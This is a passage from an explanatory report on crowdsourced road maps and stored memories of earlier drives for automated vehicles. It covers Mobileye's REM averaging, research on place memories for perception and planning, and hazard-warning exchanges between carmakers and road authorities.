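The finished map goes back to the cars, which find their position on it by recognising the same signs and poles. It is small enough to send over a mobile network. Mobileye said in 2021 that it had mapped 25,000 kilometres of road in Japan in 24 hours, and that the map took up 400 megabytes, or 16 kilobytes per kilometre.

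It is less clear how quickly the map changes when a road does. Shashua said in January 2021 that Mobileye was updating the map monthly and eventually wanted to update it within minutes. Two months later, Mobileye's *HD Maps vs AV Maps* (2021) described the Roadbook as reflecting the road in "near-real time". Mobileye may have meant only that its servers process new data continuously. It gave no figure for how long a correction, such as a newly closed lane, takes to reach a car.

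### What averaging can remove

Because satellite positioning is so imprecise, a map made from a single drive would be too inaccurate for steering. Averaging makes up for much of this. Suppose every car that passes a sign records its position with a typical error of 3 metres, and each car's error is independent of the others. After N traversals, the typical error of the average is

3 metres / √N

With 100 traversals, that is 3/10, or 0.3 metres. The average improves because some cars place the sign too far left and others too far right, and these errors largely cancel. But halving the error takes four times as many traversals. Reaching 10 centimetres, the accuracy Mobileye quotes for locating a car on its map, would take 900 traversals.

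Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the cars share. If a tall building reflects satellite signals so that every car's position shifts half a metre east, the average shifts by the same amount. The typical total error is then √(0.5² + 3²/N) metres.

| Traversals | Independent errors only | With a shared error of 0.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 m | 3.04 m |
| 10 | 0.95 m | 1.07 m |
| 100 | 0.30 m | 0.58 m |
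| 900 | 0.10 m | 0.51 m |
| 10,000 | 0.03 m | 0.50 m |

Repeated trips by one car average out its random errors but not its fixed ones, such as the error from a camera mounted slightly crooked. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026), a study at Renault and the University of Technology of Compiègne, simulated fleets of 5 to 50 cars mapping traffic signs. Each sensor had a fixed error, and each sign measurement had random noise added. If most of the data for a quiet street comes from one resident's car, with a fixed error of 1 metre and a random error of 3 metres, 100 trips by that car leave an error of about 1.04 metres. One trip each by 100 such cars would leave about 0.32 metres, because their fixed errors point in different directions and partly cancel out.

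Missed signs follow a similar pattern. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues assumed that a typical camera misses about 10% of signs. Extra cars make up for random misses, but if a tree has grown over the sign, they will probably all miss it.

Mobileye argues that many shared position errors are harmless, because a car needs to know where things within about 200 metres are relative to itself, not their exact coordinates on the globe. If the building shifts the recorded positions of the sign, the kerb and the driven path half a metre east together, a car that finds its position from the sign will still drive in the middle of the lane. This is a good argument about errors in satellite positioning, but it doesn't cover errors that move one feature relative to another, such as when a certain camera model consistently places kerbs too far away.

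Research outside Mobileye supports the basic method. *An End-to-End System for Crowdsourced 3d Maps for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) describes a system that combined data from many journeys by cars with consumer-grade equipment. According to Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues, the system located traffic signs to within a metre.

### Working out the rules from what drivers do

A camera can record where a traffic light hangs, but the position alone may not show which lane the light controls. Shashua listed five kinds of information that Mobileye takes largely from drivers' behaviour: drivable paths, which lane has priority, which lights and crosswalks belong to which lane, where to stop or yield, and the usual speed. Tesla's learned routes also draw on how people drive.

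The driven path is most useful where there are no lane markings. On an unmarked country road, drivers keep mostly to their own side, so grouping cars by direction gives two paths where the camera detects only asphalt. When snow covers the markings on other roads, a car can find its position from signs and poles, then follow the path that earlier cars took in clear weather.

Parked cars can distort this path. If residents park along one side every night, drivers swing out to pass them, and the average path will include that swing even on mornings when the spaces are empty.

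*Relevant traffic light mapping and navigation*, a Mobileye patent by Peker, Madmony and colleagues, describes a system that works out which traffic light governs which lane. It uses each light's position and colour together with the lane and motion of cars. If cars in the left lane of a junction with two lights often set off while light A is green and light B is red, light A probably governs that lane, wherever the two lights hang.

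*Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (Monninger, Weber and Staab, 2023) tested this idea independently of Mobileye on a public set of recorded drives and found that basic statistical methods worked. One method rejects wrong matches with a hypothesis test, which calculates how unlikely the observed driving would be if the light governed the lane.

Such a test could work like this, using invented figures. Suppose that when a light governs a lane, 1% of the cars that cross the stop line do so on red. The servers have records of 40 crossings from the left lane, and light B was red during five of them. If light B governed that lane, the chance of five or more crossings on red would be about 1 in 20,000, so the system can reject the match.

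This test would go wrong in a lane where drivers are allowed to turn right on red, because many of them would cross the line on red even though the light applies to them. The system therefore has to treat turning cars separately. When two lights always change together, drivers' behaviour doesn't show which one they are obeying. A wrong match there does no harm until the city changes the timing.

Eshet and Braunstein explain in more detail how the servers infer stopping points. When a car stops near a junction, it uploads its position and whether another vehicle was in front. If five cars stop 1, 2, 3, 9 and 16 metres before a junction with no painted line, the average is 6.2 metres. If the cars at 9 and 16 metres were queuing behind others, the servers discard those two stops and the average becomes 2 metres, a sensible place to stop. The servers can also discard a stop far from all the rest.

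The servers could infer right of way from similar evidence. If drivers on a side street slow down whenever a car approaches on the main street, while drivers on the main street carry on, the main street has priority in practice. The servers need many encounters between cars to establish this, because a driver who meets nobody at the junction reveals little about who should yield. The result can be a useful backup to road signs. Mobileye's *The Why and How of Making HD Maps for Automated Vehicles* gives the example of a stop sign that somebody has knocked over.

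A simple average can misrepresent the usual speed on a street, even though usual speed seems the easiest to calculate. If 60 cars drive along a street at 50 kilometres an hour and 40 drive along it at 10 in the rush hour, the mean is 34, a speed nobody drove at. The map needs separate figures for free and congested traffic, or at least the median, which is 50 here.

### When most drivers set a bad example

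The usual speed in Mobileye's map is the speed of traffic "notwithstanding the posted speed limit". Shashua said a self-driving car needs this figure to avoid obstructing traffic. But if the limit on a street is 30 miles an hour and most people drive at 38, a car that copies them carries 60% more energy into a collision than a car at the limit. More data would only confirm the figure of 38, because habitual speeding, like the shared error in the averaging calculation, doesn't average out.

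One remedy is to store the speed limit and the usual speed separately and never let the car exceed the lower of the two. On a sharp bend with a limit of 60 where everyone drives at 35, the car would slow to 35. On the street where everyone drives at 38, it would stay at 30. The drawback is that other drivers may tailgate or overtake it. It is unclear which rule each carmaker applies.

Cutting corners is harder to correct. Mobileye's *Cloud-Enhanced Driver-Assist™ Takes ADAS to the Next Level* (2022) says its map can supply the line that drivers typically take round a corner. Suppose that on one bend, 60 drivers in 100 put their wheels 40 centimetres over the centre of the road, and the other 40 stay 40 centimetres inside it. The average path is 8 centimetres over the centre. Many of the 60 probably cut the corner only because they could see that nobody was coming. The average path doesn't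 include that condition, so a car could follow it when a lorry is coming the other way.

If the road has a centre line, the software can detect that the driven path crosses it. Unmarked roads, where a car depends most on the driven path, have no such line, so the software would have to estimate the middle of the road from the edges, or move the path to one side when the view round a bend is blocked.

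Cars that steer by the map may also reinforce its mistakes. They follow the stored path and upload their own movements, which look like new evidence that the path is right. Eshet and Braunstein propose examining where drivers intervene and adjusting the stored path there. That would help if drivers object to the path, but if the path cuts a corner, a driver who would have cut it anyway has no reason to take over.

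When a hedge blocks the view at a junction, drivers are sometimes right to creep past the painted line before they stop. Mobileye says one advantage of its map is that it shows the best place for a clear view. That place may be good for watching traffic, but it could also be in the middle of a crosswalk.

### How many cars use it, and how well it works

More than a million vehicles had contributed data to REM by early 2021, according to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). In July 2026, Mobileye (2026) reported data from over 8 million vehicles covering 34 billion miles in the previous year. It said the system covered more than 95% of public roads in the United States and Europe, and that five of the world's ten largest carmakers contributed data. These are all the company's own figures.

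Thirty-four billion miles a year is about 150 million kilometres a day, far below what Mobileye once expected. In 2021, when the cars were sending about 8 million kilometres a day, Shashua predicted a billion a day by 2024. The 2026 figures also average only 4,250 miles per vehicle, about a third of what many people drive in a year. Some cars may have joined partway through the year, and Mobileye says it collects data selectively.

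Even at 95% coverage, the map's quality can vary from road to road. A busy motorway may get 100 traversals in minutes, while a lane that one participating car uses each week needs almost two years. By then, the road may have changed since the early traversals.

The same July announcement added Stellantis, the owner of Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, to the carmakers using the map. The first applications should reach selected models in the United States in 2027. Mobileye says the possible uses range from keeping a car in its lane on unmarked roads to hands-free driving in designated areas and conditions, with the driver still watching the road.

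Drivers in Europe have had a version for longer. By June 2022 Volkswagen was offering Travel Assist with Swarm Data, which uses the Roadbook, in electric cars from its Volkswagen, Seat and Skoda brands. Ford planned to use the map in future versions of BlueCruise, its hands-free highway driving system.

Mobileye says the map helped the Volkswagen ID.5 get the highest possible score for highway assistance from Euro NCAP, the independent European car-safety testing programme. But the score covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the map contributed. A better test would run the same car with and without the map on worn, snowy and unmarked roads, and measure how often it left its lane. The test should also include some roads that have changed since the last update, because an outdated path in the map could make the car perform worse than it would with no map.

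### Avoiding a pothole without a record of it

Shashua's five kinds of information don't include potholes, but Mobileye does collect data on road surfaces and, according to its *Our REM™ HD Mapping Technology Isn’t Just for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), offers it to the authorities who repair them. Eshet and Braunstein propose that a car could also work out where it is by comparing the bumps it detects with a stored profile of the road. A car could then use the pothole on Mill Street to find its position and still not steer around the hole.

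The driven path might still guide a car around a hole that isn't on the map. If the hole has been there for months and most drivers swerve around it, the averaged path will bend around it too. But after a crew fills the hole, nothing on the map marks the bend as out of date. If 100 recorded drives swerved by 60 centimetres and the next 50 go straight, a plain average still bends by 40 centimetres. Mobileye could give recent drives more weight, but then each path would rest on fewer drives and its position would be less precise.

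## Experiments that give a car its records of earlier drives

Mobileye's map keeps a few features of each road, such as signs and the driven path, and discards the rest. Several research groups have built something closer to a memory. They store a compressed record of what sensors detected on earlier drives and give it to the software when a car returns to the same place. In these experiments, the record makes software much better at mapping roads and spotting distant pedestrians. It improves driving less, and it barely helps one of the best planners on the harder tests when the cameras are working.

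Most of the groups used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded 20-second drives in Boston and Singapore. Its cars drove many of the same streets several times, so researchers can treat one pass as the current drive and the others as records of earlier drives.

### Writing and reading a memory

A distant child may reflect only a few dozen of a lidar's laser points, too few for software to tell the child from a small tree. But a car that drove down the same street last week will have passed close to any tree there and recorded it in detail. *Hindsight is 20/20* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses those earlier recordings. A shape that stood in the same place on every past drive probably isn't a child.

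The software builds the memory in advance. It takes up to five past drives along a stretch of road and, for each one, merges scans from several positions over 20 metres, which gives a much denser picture than a single scan. A neural network then divides the picture into cubes 30 centimetres wide and describes each occupied cube with 64 numbers. Training adjusts the network until these numbers help a detector find cars, pedestrians and cyclists, without anyone specifying what each number means. Finally, the software combines the drives by keeping the largest value of each number, and stores the results by cube position. If one number for a cube was 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 on three drives, it keeps 0.9.

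When a car returns, it uses its position to fetch the nearest stored grid and aligns the grid with its new scan. For each laser point, the software takes a weighted mix of the numbers in the surrounding 5 × 5 × 5 block of cubes and attaches it to the point. The detector then receives each point's location and a summary of what earlier cars recorded around it. The lookup takes about 3 milliseconds, out of roughly 100 for a full round of perception. Engineers can add data from new drives without retraining any network.

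Yurong You and colleagues tested four detectors on recordings by the ride-hailing company Lyft, and two of them on nuScenes as well. They trained and tested on different streets, and every test scene had records from at least two earlier drives. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, rising as a detector finds more objects and falling with false alarms. On the Lyft data, memory raised one detector's score from 22.1 to 43.7 for pedestrians and from 65.1 to 70.7 for cars. The proportional gain was largest for distant objects. The score for pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away more than tripled, from 5.7 to 19.3, while the score for cars within 30 metres barely changed.

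Data from one earlier drive through a place raised the pedestrian score to 31.4, data from two raised it to 42.7, and data from five added only one more point. A fleet would therefore need to pass a place only twice to get most of the benefit. But the detectors used single laser scans and no cameras, so the earlier drives could fill in a lot of missing information. A car that also has good cameras might gain less.

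*Learning to Detect Mobile Objects from LiDAR Scans Without Labels* (2022) uses records of earlier drives for training instead. An object that appears in one drive's scan but not in scans of the same spot from other drives can probably move, so comparing the scans can label cars and people automatically. For nearby objects, detectors trained on the first round of these labels were more than half as accurate as detectors trained on human labels. Without the comparison, the researchers could not train a decent detector on the nuScenes dataset. A car can use the trained detector on streets that nobody has recorded.

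### Memories that change as cars pass

A memory that many cars write to needs a rule for mixing new observations with old ones. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Map Prior for Autonomous Driving*, had a network learn one. Their memory is a grid covering the city, with cells 30 centimetres wide that start out empty. When a car passes, the software combines its camera data with the stored entries, draws a local map of lane dividers, crossings and road edges, and writes the improved entries back. In simplified form, the update is

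new entry = (1 − z) × old entry + z × new observation

where the network chooses z, a number between 0 and 1, for each cell. It tends to choose a higher z where the current view is good and a lower one at junctions or far from the car.

The value of z determines how quickly new observations replace old ones in the memory. With z at 0.2, the old layout of a repainted lane still makes up about half of the entry after three visits and 11% after ten. At 0.5, only an eighth would remain after three visits, but a single bad observation, such as one made while a bus blocked the camera, would replace half of a correct entry.

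Xiong and colleagues scored maps by overlap, which is the area that the predicted and true features share as a percentage of the area that either covers. Memory raised one mapping network's score from 43.0 to 48.5. The gain was larger at night, at 7.7 points, because the stored entries could include daytime views. A simple average with a fixed z did about as well as the learned update rule when the researchers tested each alone. That may be because few roads changed in the recordings, so the test required almost no forgetting.

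Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2024) designed *PreSight* to give cars a memory that would help in districts where the mapping network had never trained. They used a neural radiance field, a network that learns the three-dimensional shape and appearance of a place from many photographs. Their software ignores pixels showing vehicles and people to learn only the background, then extracts the solid surfaces with a description of what each seems to be. Training on roughly one square kilometre takes about 20 hours on one data-centre processor. The car carries only the extracted surfaces.

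The researchers trained mapping networks in Boston and one district of Singapore, then tested them in two other Singapore districts, using 82 earlier scenes from those districts as the memory. Adding the memory raised one network's average precision from 11.1 with live cameras alone to 25.7. Adding stored lidar scans instead raised it only to 16.9. A version that used the memory without live cameras scored 19.8, so in these unfamiliar districts the earlier records were more useful for mapping than the live camera view.

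Yuan and colleagues also ran the 2023 method on this test, with a different mapping network. It raised the overlap score from 25.8 to 26.5, while their own memory raised it to 34.4. In a test of labelling the space around the car, their memory raised the score for fixed surroundings from 38.2 to 50.5, but the score for vehicles, people and other movable things stayed at 24.4. The 2022 lidar memory had helped most with pedestrians, possibly because it kept traces of where people had been on earlier drives, which the 2024 software deliberately removed.

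### What the 2026 experiments add

Zhou and Krähenbühl (2026), in *Compressed Map Priors for 3D Perception*, put the memory inside the network. They gave a camera-based detector a table of numbers that it looks up by position, and trained the table together with the rest of the network. A network's weights normally have no index of places, but the researchers built one into this network. They store each number as a single bit, so the table needs only 32 kilobytes per square kilometre.

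On nuScenes, the table improved all three detectors tested. The average precision of the strongest rose from 32.9 to 36.6. In a separate comparison, an overall detection score rose from 0.394 to 0.434 with the table and to 0.409 with an adapted form of the 2023 memory. As in the lidar study, the benefit was greatest for distant cars. However, it kept growing as the number of past traversals rose to between 7 and 17, whereas the benefit of the lidar memory levelled off after two. This is plausible because training builds up each entry gradually, while the lidar system stores its detections directly.

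The drawback is that the table needs more training whenever a place changes. Engineers can reduce the computation this takes by freezing the rest of the network and retraining only the table. But different places can share an entry, so engineers can't delete one street's entries without affecting any other places that share them.

Better detection doesn't necessarily lead to better driving, and two studies from the summer of 2026 tested driving plans directly. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) used Google Street View pictures as the memory, storing a numerical summary of one picture for every 5 metres of each lane. As the car drives, the software retrieves the 20 summaries for the next 100 metres of its planned route. The planner, a network that turns camera images into a path, can then use information about a crosswalk around the corner before the car's cameras can detect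 it. In one left turn, this lowered the planned speed from 24 to 18 kilometres an hour.

They tested four planners on NAVSIM v2, a benchmark of difficult moments from real drives. Its score, out of 100, reflects how well a planner avoids collisions, stays on the road, obeys traffic lights, makes progress and keeps the ride comfortable.

| Planner | Cameras only | Cameras and Street View memory |
|---|---|---|
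| LTF | 24.7 | 32.4 |
| GTRS-DP | 26.3 | 30.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| DrivoR | 48.9 | 49.6 |

The weakest planner gained the most and the strongest gained the least. In a separate test with LTF, retrieving pictures along the planned route added 2.7 points, while retrieving the nearest pictures added only 0.4.

Memory helped most when the cameras failed. Simulated heavy mud on the lenses cut GTRS-Dense's score from 44.9 to 21.0 without memory, and from 48.6 to 32.8 with it. That is still a poor score, so the memory might help a car pull over but would not justify continuing the drive.

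### Driving with the cameras removed

In August 2026, three researchers at the engineering company Bosch took this further by testing a planner that received no current camera images. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) started with DrivoR, the strongest planner in the Street View study. The researchers ran its camera network over the training drives and stored the output for each position. In the test, the planner retrieved up to ten stored records from within 20 metres, at most one from each earlier pass, and a small network compressed them and filtered out much of the old traffic. The planner also received the car's current speed and a command such as "turn left".

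The two main benchmarks were NAVSIM v1 and Bench2Drive. In NAVSIM v1, the planner gets one moment from a real drive and plans the next four seconds, and a computer checks the plan against what the other road users went on to do. In Bench2Drive, the planner drives 220 routes in a simulator, where its mistakes affect what happens next.

| What the planner received | NAVSIM v1 score | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive routes completed successfully |
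|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cameras nor memory | 72.9 | 11.6 | 2.4% |
| Memory | 91.1 | 34.7 | 9.5% |
| Cameras | 93.7 | 61.0 | 30.5% |
| Cameras and memory | 93.7 | 63.2 | 33.6% |

On NAVSIM v1, a planner with no view of the traffic scored within three points of the same planner with cameras. Löwens and colleagues take this mainly as a criticism of the benchmark. The planner's data include the car's acceleration, so if the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the planner could use that and a record of the junction to keep braking. It also drove more slowly where its records suggested heavy traffic, and a slow car is unlikely to hit anything within the benchmark's four-second test.

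Bench2Drive gives fewer such clues, because each route starts with the car standing still. There the memory-only planner hit more pedestrians and ran more red lights. On the 30 routes with pedestrians or cyclists, it succeeded once, while the planner with cameras succeeded 11 times. In another simulator, the researchers inserted unexpected vehicles into 21 scenes. The memory-only planner scored 28.1, worse than the 39.2 it scored with neither cameras nor memory. The test was small, but its result fits the obvious danger that a record of a normally clear road can make a car drive faster than it should when something is in the way.

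The last row of the table matters most for real cars, which have working cameras nearly all the time. Adding memory to the cameras made no difference on NAVSIM v1. On Bench2Drive it added about seven successful routes out of 220, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The Street View study fits this better than its headline gains suggest. On NAVSIM v2, its memory improved DrivoR by 0.7 points, and the Bosch memory improved the same planner by 0.6. The two groups' scores for DrivoR without memory differed by 2.2 points, more than either gain, so neither gain is convincing. Yeon and colleagues found a larger gain for DrivoR, 2.7 points, on a second set of scenes where all the planners scored much higher.

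Memory could still be more useful than these figures suggest. A human driver scores 94.8 on NAVSIM v1, so DrivoR had almost no room to improve. There is plenty of room to improve on Bench2Drive, but many of its scenarios test reactions to other road users, and records of earlier drives can't show where those road users are now. Neither benchmark focuses on cases where memory should help most, such as a hidden stop sign or a lane that ends beyond a bend.

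Some recent systems have memories that are not tied to places. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes a store of situations that a driving model handled badly. The software searches it for road layouts and traffic similar to the current scene. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) describes a store of 110,335 recorded paths, from which the software retrieves the 300 closest to the manoeuvre it predicts. Such a memory might help a car handle the pothole on Mill Street by retrieving a similar case from elsewhere, but the car can't learn from it that the pothole is there.

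### Networks that had memorised the test roads

All these experiments compare a network that has a memory with an ordinary network, which may itself have stored some places in its weights during training. Lilja, Fu and colleagues investigated this in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) for networks that draw a map of the road from current sensor data. They found that about 80% of validation samples and 85% of test samples in nuScenes lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, a larger collection from six American cities, the figures were 45% and 42%.

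The researchers then divided both collections again so that the training and test streets were different but mostly came from the same cities. The average precision of the best camera-based network on nuScenes fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on that dataset and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. The training streets in Argoverse 2 were more varied, since it covers about 17 square kilometres and nuScenes covers about 5.

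Two results besides the lower score on new streets point to memorisation. The lower score alone could simply mean that the new streets are harder. In the first result, a network trained on the original division correctly drew a side road that no camera could see and a lane divider hidden behind trucks, using only the current images. In the second, the researchers trained a network on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original division but by no more than 0.7 when the training and test streets were separate, because extra pictures of the same streets mostly help a network memorise those streets.

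So a network's weights can act as a rough map, which the network reproduces when it recognises nearby buildings and signs. It learned to do this because the correct answer in training was the map itself. It wouldn't learn where a pothole is in this way unless the training answers included potholes.

Overlap between training and test streets can also hide the value of a separate memory. When Xiong and colleagues divided the Boston data so that training and test streets didn't overlap, their mapping network scored 22.2 without memory, about half its score on the original division. Adding the memory then raised the score by 6.9 points instead of 5.5, probably because the network hadn't already learned the test streets during training. Zhou and Krähenbühl used the original division, which is reasonable for a memory meant for familiar roads, but their results provide little evidence about new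 ones.

Planners may be less prone to this. When Löwens and colleagues removed every Pittsburgh drive from the training data of the camera-based planner DrivoR, its score in Pittsburgh rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. In a similar test on Bench2Drive, the score barely changed. A planner produces only a few seconds of driving, mostly along road the cameras can see, whereas a mapping network is also scored on drawing lanes they can't see. These results come from one planner, and others might behave differently.

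### Storage, position errors and changed roads

The methods need vastly different amounts of storage. The last column below shows the estimated storage each would need for 250 square miles, about the size of the expansion Waymo announced in October 2026.

| Memory | Reported size | Estimate for 250 square miles |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar features, You and colleagues | 32 MB per scene, one scene every 10 metres | 26 TB, with 20 miles of street per square mile |
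| City-wide grid of Xiong and colleagues, size as reported by Yuan and colleagues | 38 GB for Boston Seaport | 3.8 TB |
| Extracted surfaces, Yuan and colleagues | 3.5 GB for Boston Seaport | 350 GB |
| Street View summaries, Yeon and colleagues | 939 MB for 6.5 km² | 94 GB |
| Learned table, Zhou and Krähenbühl | 32 KB per km² | 21 MB |

A company's servers could hold even the largest of these, and a car could download only the parts near its route. Storage is therefore unlikely to be the reason cars lack such memories.

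Errors in the car's estimated position affect some designs more than others. In the 2022 lidar study, a typical error of 20 centimetres did little harm, but an error of 1 metre cut the pedestrian score to 16.7, below the 22.1 that the detector scored without any memory. With typical errors of 1.5 metres along the road and 75 centimetres across it, the Bosch planner still scored 86.9 on NAVSIM v1, down from 91.1 but far above its 72.9 without memory. The lidar system is more sensitive because it attaches stored numbers to individual laser points, so a shift of 1 metre can give a pedestrian the numbers stored for a nearby wall. The planner needs only a general description of the road ahead. A memory of potholes would need position estimates about as precise as those the lidar system needs.

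Researchers have done the least testing on roads that have changed since the earlier drives. You and colleagues warned that a snowstorm or an accident could make records of those drives misleading, but they had no recordings to test this with. Yeon and colleagues came closest to testing it, by replacing the stored pictures with pictures from 500 metres away. Their software includes a fallback, a set of learned values it can use when the retrieved pictures don't fit the current scene. With the replaced pictures, the planner scored 45.3 with the fallback and 38.5 without it, compared with 44.9 when it had no memory.

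That safeguard is useful, but pictures of the wrong street are fairly easy to reject. A street where a crew has closed one lane looks almost the same as it did last month, so the software might accept an old record that shows the lane open. Some of the memories in the Bosch study came from drives recorded weeks after the test scene. This was acceptable for a benchmark, but a real car would have only older records, which may be out of date.

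Researchers have so far tested these memories of places only on recordings and in simulators, so there is no evidence yet about crashes or interventions on real roads. None of the studies measured whether a car avoided a pothole. The lidar memory's cubes are small enough to record a hole half a metre wide, but it was trained only to detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so the stored numbers may not describe the road surface. To test whether memory helps cars avoid potholes, researchers could record the same streets before potholes appear, while they are there and after crews fill them. They could then compare how many holes planners hit with and without memory, and how often they swerve where the road is smooth.

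## Hazard warnings passed between companies, cities and drivers

Even a complete record of one fleet's drives doesn't include the ice that a rival's car encountered ten minutes ago. Carmakers do share some hazard information with each other, mainly in Europe and mainly as short warnings for human drivers.

When companies pool their hazard reports, fewer cars reach a hazard without warning. Suppose ice forms on a road where a car passes every three minutes on average, and five companies each made a fifth of the cars. If each company warns only its own cars, five cars reach the ice unwarned, one from each company, and each company's first car takes an average of 15 minutes to arrive. If the companies pool their reports, only one car reaches the ice unwarned. Real gains are smaller, because some cars won't detect the ice and warnings take time to travel.

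### Waymo's potholes on Waze

Hawkins reports in *Waymo is offering to help cities fix their potholes* that Waymo built its pothole detection so that its own cars could slow down and avoid damage or injury to a passenger. The system combines cameras and radar with accelerometers, which measure how the car tilts and moves on an uneven surface. It automatically logs every pothole the cars encounter. Officials in several cities assumed that Waymo kept such a log and asked for help.

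In 2025 a local news broadcast showed a Waymo driving through a water-filled pothole in San Francisco, apparently without slowing. Waymo's spokesperson told Hawkins that such experiences help improve the technology across the fleet. That sounds like retraining rather than a record that would warn the next car about that pothole.

In the April 2026 pilot, Waymo sends its data to Waze for Cities, a free service where road departments can view it alongside potholes reported by drivers. Drivers get the warnings in Waze and Google Maps, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo robotaxis are helping cities map potholes. Could Philly be next?* (2026). Waze users check the reports, which makes a city less likely to send a crew to a hole that isn't there.

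The 500 or so potholes on the list at launch came from the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The Miami Herald reported that Los Angeles alone has 23,000 miles of streets, so even if all 500 potholes had been there, the list would have averaged one for every 46 miles. Waymo serves only part of each area, and it may have left out doubtful cases when it checked the data before release.

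More reports may not get potholes filled sooner. Los Angeles repaired 310 miles of road in the year to June 2025, down from 850 a decade earlier, so the city may lack repair capacity more than it lacks information.

Waymo does not appear to have published results since April, such as how many potholes users rejected or how many the cities filled. By July, Waze could route motorcyclists around potholes, according to Carscoops' *Waze Can Now Steer Motorcyclist Around Potholes And Speed Bumps* (2026), but it is unclear whether this uses Waymo's data. The pilot is weak evidence that rivals will share data, because Waymo and Waze both belong to Alphabet.

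### From a Volvo to a Mercedes

Data for Road Safety, a European data exchange, connects rival carmakers. BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo Cars are among those that joined, according to HERE, a mapping company that is also a member. The exchange grew out of a 2017 meeting of transport ministers, the European Commission and industry. It has 21 partners, according to the *Data for Road Safety* page of ERTICO, a transport-technology partnership whose chief executive chairs the exchange.

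Csepinszky (2025), in *ERTICO-ITS Europe activities relevant to Mobility Data Infrastructure*, lists the rules. Members exchange data free of charge, each must give something in return for what it gets, and nobody may use the data for anything except safety warnings. The exchange supports a 2013 EU regulation on free safety information for road users, which covers eight kinds of event:

- temporarily slippery roads
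- animals, people, obstacles or debris on the road
- unprotected accident sites
- short-term road works
- reduced visibility
- wrong-way drivers
- unmanaged road blockages
- exceptional weather

Potholes are not on the list. A separate EU regulation on traffic data has a category for "poor road conditions", but the exchange would probably not pass on a warning about the hole on Mill Street.

The exchange is better suited to ice. Say a Volvo brakes on an icy bend at 7 a.m. and its anti-lock brakes activate. The car reports the event and its position to Volvo's servers, and Volvo shares the report in SENSORIS, a common format for vehicle sensor data. Another member, the aggregator, cleans up reports from several carmakers and puts them into a consistent form. A "creator" then combines them, perhaps with data from outside the exchange, and decides whether to declare a slippery road. If it does,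 it writes the warning in DATEX II, a format that road authorities use. A service provider sends the warning to drivers near the bend, including Mercedes drivers.

Combining the reports is difficult because carmakers detect slipperiness in different ways. In Luleå University of Technology's *New research enables private cars to inform the Swedish Transport Administration* (2026), Sofia Sollén, who developed methods for weighting such data, said that anti-lock brake activation is highly reliable evidence. Other systems can detect slippery conditions earlier and over a wider area, but with more uncertainty. A warning system might therefore issue a warning after one hard stop on ice but wait for several weaker signals to agree.

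Csepinszky's description ends with a warning to the driver. A carmaker could also send the warning to its driving software, but the rules he lists don't require this. So a self-driving car could be connected to the exchange and still approach the bend at its usual speed.

Sweden's road agency has joined the free exchange, but it also buys slipperiness data from Volvo and NIRA Dynamics, a Volkswagen subsidiary. It pays 7 million kronor (€635,000) a year, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Sweden uses real-time car data to detect slippy roads* (2025). The agency gets 300 million measurement points, compared with the 3,000 it used to collect with its own test vehicles. If that is a year's supply, each point costs about a fifth of a euro cent. The agency probably buys the data because it also wants to use it for winter maintenance, such as deciding where to spread salt, and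 the exchange allows its free data to be used only for warning drivers.

It is hard to tell how many warnings pass between car brands. ERTICO's announcement of the exchange's first impact report, *Data for Road Safety publishes its first impact report*, listed six countries with results but gave no figures. In the European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States’ 2025 ITS reports* (2026), 17 countries reported that a safety-information service covered more than 90% of their main roads, three reported less than 30%, and seven reported no coverage. The Commission also found too little data from private companies on the national websites meant to collect it.

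Such services can be fairly quick where they work. Slovenia told the Commission that it had cut the time to detect an incident from six minutes to three, and the time to inform road users from three minutes to one. Together these add up to four minutes, which is too late to warn the next car on a busy road but in time for most of the cars that follow.

### Radio messages with an expiry time

Cars can also warn each other directly by short-range radio, without a company's server or a mobile signal. Europe's standard hazard message is called a DENM, for Decentralized Environmental Notification Message. Its main fields might look like this for the icy bend:

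| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Type | Slippery road, with a sub-code for ice |
| Position | Coordinates of the ice |
| Detection time | 7:00 a.m. |
| Validity time | 600 seconds, the default |
| Area of relevance | Traffic approaching the ice, within 1 kilometre |

The warning's type is a number from a fixed list, so any brand of car can interpret it. The SRTI Working Group's *Safety related message sets* (2025) has a table that matches these numbers to the codes in other formats, including DATEX II. A road authority can use the table to turn a warning from its own system into a radio message.

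At 7:10, each car that received the DENM discards it unless a newer one has arrived. The sender can cancel it earlier, and another vehicle that finds the road clear can send a message contradicting it. Tesla and Waymo both struggle to find out when a closed street has reopened, but a DENM expires without any evidence that the hazard has gone.

The drawback is that a warning can expire while the hazard remains. If equipped cars pass at random, on average once every g minutes, and each sends a warning that lasts T minutes, the share of the time with a live warning is

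1 − e^(−T/g)

With ten-minute warnings and an equipped car every two minutes, this is more than 99%. On a quiet road with an equipped car every 25 minutes, it is only 33%, although the ice is there all morning. Hour-long warnings would raise the figure to 91%, but drivers would then get warnings about ice that had melted up to an hour earlier.

The European Commission reported that European road operators had installed about 5,900 roadside radio units by January 2026. These units and related services over mobile networks together covered 32,700 kilometres of the EU's main roads, including 12,000 kilometres with only the mobile service. Authorities had also registered more than 4,200 units in vehicles, including public transport.

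These figures don't cover private cars, which matter most for direct warnings because both vehicles need a radio. If 10% of cars had one, only 1% of encounters between two cars could produce a warning. Roadside units help by passing messages to equipped cars that arrive after the sender has left.

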